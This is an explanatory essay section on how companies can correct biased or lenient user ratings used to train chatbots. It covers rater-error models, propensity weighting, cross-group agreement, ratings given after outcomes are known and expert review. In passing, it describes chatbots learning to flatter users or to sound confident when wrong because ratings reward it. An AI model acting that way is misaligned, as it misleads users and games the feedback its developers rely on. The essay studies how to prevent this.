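In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how each rater errs when nobody knows the right answers. The method requires several people to rate the same items. It starts with a guess about each item, such as the majority verdict, and works out how often each person departs from it in each direction. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to the people who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

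These error rates determine how much evidence a click gives about an answer's quality. Suppose invested users mark 30% of failures and 3% of sound answers as bad, while other users mark 70% and 10%.

| Click | From an invested user | From another user |
|---|---|---|
| Bad mark: how many times likelier on a failure than on a sound answer | 10 | 7 |
| Good mark: how many times likelier on a sound answer than on a failure | 1.4 | 3 |

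An invested user's complaint is slightly better evidence of a failure than another user's complaint, but her approval is much weaker evidence of success. A company that gave less weight to all feedback from invested users would discount some of its best evidence of failures.

The Dawid–Skene method works well when few raters are bad. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of them adversarial, with three labels per item. Dawid–Skene got 88.2% of the items right, compared with 81.2% for majority vote. Its advantage grew when annotators made more errors on one kind of item than on the other, as lenient users would.

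But the method assumes that people err independently of each other. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explains that the errors must come from mistakes or inattention, not from systematic bias related to the content. Invested users can be lenient without breaking this assumption if each lets different failures pass, but not if they all excuse the same ones. If three invested users approve a confidently worded wrong deadline and two other people object, the method initially labels the answer as fine and records an error against the two who were right. After enough answers like this, it gives their objections hardly any weight.

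Researchers have found the same problem in AI models that check claims. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) warns that under the Dawid–Skene method, agreement on a false claim can count as evidence that it is true. *JABER* (2026) tries to avoid this. Whenever judges agree, it considers both that the label may be right and that the judges may share a bias, and it updates both explanations as new judgments come in.

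A safer approach is to have experts establish the truth for a sample of answers and measure each group's error rates against that. The company can then estimate how often any other kind of answer fails:

share of failures = (bad marks − false alarms) / (failures caught − false alarms),

where the last three terms are the percentages of all answers, sound answers and failures that a group marks as bad. If invested users mark 13.8% of answers about pensions as bad, the estimate is (13.8 − 3) / (30 − 3) = 40%. If other users mark 34% of them, it is (34 − 10) / (70 − 10), also 40%. The two groups seemed to disagree, but their clicks imply the same failure rate. The estimate from invested users is less precise, because dividing by 27 points instead of 60 magnifies chance variation. It also assumes that people are as lenient about pensions as about the answers in the sample.

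### Rater models in AI training

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) used a Dawid–Skene model to estimate each annotator's reliability and infer which response was better in two collections of preference data. They then gave more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed. On a benchmark of hard questions, one model's win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Another model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, although that model improved slightly on a second benchmark.

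Their method also turned many disputed comparisons into ties, which it left out of training. In one collection, the share of ties rose from 12% to 29%. If invested users and other people disagreed about the 60-day deadline, the company might drop the comparison, and the reward model would learn nothing about the error.

Applying the method to a chatbot's ordinary users is harder, because usually only one person sees each answer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest a way around this. A company shows each user pairs of answers from a stronger and a weaker model and counts how often the user picks the stronger one. They assume that

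P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2),

where μ is how often careful judges pick it and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 74%, a user who picks the stronger model 62% of the time has an η of 0.5.

Cai and Li trained a model using only the choices of the 80% of simulated users who seemed most attentive. Its win rate against the untrained model was 1 to 6 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on everyone's choices. But the simulated users' only fault was carelessness. Someone who devotedly prefers the weaker model would get a low η, just like someone who clicks at random.

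Another family of models estimates severity instead of error rates. The many-facet Rasch model, which testing experts use to adjust for strict and lenient examiners, has a simple form for thumbs ratings:

log-odds of a thumbs-up = quality of the answer − severity of the rater.

An answer of quality 0 gets a thumbs-up 73% of the time from a rater with severity −1 and 27% of the time from one with severity +1. The model can produce the same estimate of the answer's quality from either rater's judgments. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies a version of the model to ratings of summaries, adding terms for the aspect being judged and the steps of the rating scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, used the model to correct for rater severity in summary ratings collected by OpenAI.

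The adjustment works only if strict and lenient people rate some of the same answers. If subscribers and newcomers never rate the same answers, the company could add 1 to the quality of every answer that subscribers rated and 1 to every subscriber's severity, and the predicted clicks would stay the same. The company could not tell from the data whether subscribers were lenient or got better answers.

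Researchers can represent a person who is lenient only about failures by adding a term for particular combinations of rater and item. *Rating the Raters* used such a term to check whether AI models judged hateful comments differently depending on which group the comments attacked. A similar term could show whether invested users are lenient about their own chatbot's errors, but the company would first have to know which answers contained errors.

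### Allowing for the ratings nobody gave

Most answers get no rating, and the people who do rate may be unusual. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this by dividing each rating by the probability that the person would give one. Schnabel and colleagues applied it to recommender systems, such as those that suggest films, in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016).

Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 10% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down, the company gets 16 positive and 20 negative clicks, so only 44% of the clicks are positive. Weighting each positive click by 1/0.02 = 50 and each negative one by 1/0.10 = 10 recovers the 800 satisfied and 200 dissatisfied users.

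But the company sees only the clicks. It would also get 16 and 20 clicks if only 500 users were satisfied, and 3.2% of them and 4% of the dissatisfied users clicked. According to *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025), the method depends heavily on accurate probabilities, and the weights make its results more variable.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) measured how much selection bias distorts chatbot ratings. They took AI responses that GPT-4 had already graded and simulated users who were more likely to rate bad ones. The true share of good responses was 62%, but only 26% of the simulated clicks were positive. Weighting by how often users rated each topic raised the estimate to 38%. Adding rough assumptions about how often satisfied users click, and how much more often dissatisfied users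 do, raised it to 55%, with a range of 38% to 72%.

Those assumptions could increase the error with invested users, who may keep quiet about failures. Suppose 80% of the answers they get are good, and they click thumbs-up on 4% of the good ones and thumbs-down on only 2% of the bad ones. The positivity rate is then 89%, already too high. A company that assumed dissatisfied users were 2.5 times as likely to click, as Morandi and Viswanathan did for a typical topic, would raise it to 95%.

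Behaviour such as copying an answer has a similar problem, because someone can like an answer without copying it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, trained a reward model that estimates both whether a person liked a response and whether they were the type to react. On one dataset with simulated reactions, it explained 79% of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 59% for plain propensity weighting and 55% for treating every uncopied response as disliked. The method assumes that people rightly liked any response they copied, so if a subscriber pasted the wrong deadline into her calendar, it would count that response as a success.

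None of these methods makes a lenient click stricter. Even Morandi and Viswanathan's simulated users always clicked honestly once they decided to click.

### Looking for agreement across groups

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users add context to posts. It publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The algorithm predicts each rating roughly as

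average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's slant × note's slant).

A note needs support from both sides to score well on helpfulness, because support from only one side counts mostly as slant. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a simpler rule, max-min agreement, which ranks each statement by its approval in the group that likes it least.

The simple rule would help with thumbs ratings. Invested users approve of the wrong deadline 70% of the time and other users 30%, so the wrong deadline scores 30%. An answer that both groups approve of 90% of the time scores 90%.

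But the rule can fail with side-by-side comparisons. In the earlier example, invested users picked the correct answer 30% of the time and other users picked it 65% of the time. The correct answer's lowest support is therefore 30%, and the wrong answer wins because its lowest is 35%. When each user counted equally, the correct answer won with 58%. Requiring agreement lets any group block an answer, including the biased group. The rule also doesn't correct for flattery that both groups enjoy.

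### Asking again once the outcome is known

The subscriber rated her answer before she could know whether the deadline was right. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of rating advice after learning how it turned out. They trained one shopping chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, with AI models as the raters. They then had 200 people shop with one or the other. Each person needed a product with a certain feature and had to ask the chatbot which products had it.

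| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction just after deciding (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots equally until they found out what they had bought. In one example, the first chatbot gave the wrong resolution for two televisions.

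The shoppers had no history with either chatbot, so this is evidence that later ratings catch errors people missed at first, whatever the reason. An invested user might still make excuses for the chatbot, as when a subscriber whose appeal arrived too late blames herself for not checking. The company could reduce this problem by asking her for a fact, such as whether the tax office accepted the appeal, instead of her opinion of the answer. It would also need to ask people who have cancelled, since a failed appeal may be why they left.

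Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes to avoid the practical and ethical problems of exposing people to real consequences. But a simulation has to contain the right information. If the AI model running it also used the wrong 60-day deadline, the simulated appeal would succeed.

### Having someone else review the ratings

Employers have long known that managers can rate their own staff too generously. Many use calibration committees, in which senior managers review the ratings, question the supervisors who gave them and change those that seem wrong. Grabner, Künneke and Moers (2020), in *How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias*, studied 952 supervisors at a professional services firm. Supervisors who appeared to inflate their subordinates' ratings got lower ratings themselves, and those who distinguished more clearly between strong and weak performers were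 more likely to be promoted. The study shows that the firm attached consequences to how supervisors rated, but it doesn't show that the ratings became more accurate.

The committees still draw on the supervisors' knowledge, because supervisors take part in the discussion. A chatbot company could similarly show reviewers the subscriber's rating and her reasons, along with the relevant tax rules. It can't review every click, but it could review a random sample and use the results to estimate each group's error rates.

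Cai and Li suggest rewarding attentive users with credits or badges. A similar incentive worked in an experiment by Angelovski and colleagues, where paying managers for accuracy removed favouritism. The reward should depend on answers that experts have checked, because users rewarded for agreeing with the company's opinion would learn to guess it.

### Leaving facts out of the thumbs

A company could also use ratings only for matters of taste, such as tone, length and humour, and judge accuracy in other ways. Experts can check answers about tax rules, software can compare a claim with its source, and tests can show whether code runs. The company would then have to ask users a narrower question, such as "Did you like how this was written?"

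This wouldn't separate the two completely. Users may like confident answers, and a chatbot could learn to sound confident when it is wrong. At Meta, the version trained most heavily on hearts did worst on the experts' measure of helpfulness, so the weight on user ratings would still need a limit. Some answers are also hard to classify. Whether to forgive a friend is more than a matter of taste, but no expert can look up the answer.

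*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, who may be extending the designers' own judgment, supplying evidence, or exercising authority over how the AI should behave. A user's rating of an answer about a tax deadline is evidence, which a company can reasonably correct if it turns out to be wrong. A user's rating of how warmly the chatbot greets them is closer to a decision that belongs to the user.

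### The case against correcting

Invested users often know a chatbot better than the people a company hires to judge it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that AI models fixed the problems in their answers significantly more often when they could see users' feedback. When a fix depended on that feedback, AI judges often failed to recognise the fix and preferred the worse answer. Some research on recommender systems goes further and gives certain heavy users extra weight. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) does this for active users with unusual tastes, whose choices help counter a bias towards popular items.

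This is a strong objection to ignoring invested users and to letting an AI judge overrule them. It also counts against equal weights, which reduce an expert user's complaints, as well as her praise, to a third of their value. The objection is weak against using error rates measured on checked answers, because those rates would reflect both her expertise and her leniency. Expertise also doesn't rule out bias, since a subscriber may be the first to notice a subtle fault in a contract and still excuse a wrong date.

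Others would object that invested users' preferences, such as a liking for warmth, are legitimate. This is a valid objection to any correction that treats taste as an error. The Dawid–Skene method does this because it assumes each item has one true label, and *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) argues that it is the wrong tool where disagreement is worth preserving. Max-min agreement would also penalise a warm style that invested users love and newcomers find excessive. The objection doesn't apply to a false tax deadline, because the subscriber wants to appeal in time and would presumably prefer the right date.

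Discounting people because they are attached is also paternalistic, and it gives companies an excuse to ignore criticism. The #Keep4o protesters already felt that others were calling them attached as a way to avoid listening. Cai and Li's filter could lead a company to ignore criticism without intending to. If the company treated its new model as the stronger one, the filter would classify people who consistently preferred the old model as inattentive and drop their ratings.

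This objection is strongest against weights based on a person's feelings. It is much weaker against asking about outcomes and against weighting all users equally, which requires only a count of each account's ratings. Commitment bias makes ratings too favourable, so a simple check for abuse is whether the correction mostly reduces the influence of praise, as it should. A correction that mainly removes complaints is probably not correcting this bias. Companies could make abuse harder by choosing the method before seeing how it changes the results and by letting outsiders inspect it.

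Finally, paid raters have their own biases. Huang and colleagues estimated that the average annotator in one collection had a reliability of 0.65 in identifying the better response or a tie, where random guessing would give 0.33. Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements, but others are probably mistakes. The recruits in Naveed and Fain's experiment had no stake in the chatbot, but they still found the more accurate version less satisfying. AI judges aren't a neutral substitute, since *Rating the Raters* found that they differ from people in severity and in how they use a rating scale.

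These biases are a good reason not to replace users' opinions with paid raters' opinions as a correction. They matter less when raters check an answer against the tax rules, which leave little room for opinion. For advice and other answers that nobody can check this way, a company could collect both opinions, since paid raters have no subscription to justify and only users know what they were trying to do. It could then look closely at the cases where the two groups disagree.
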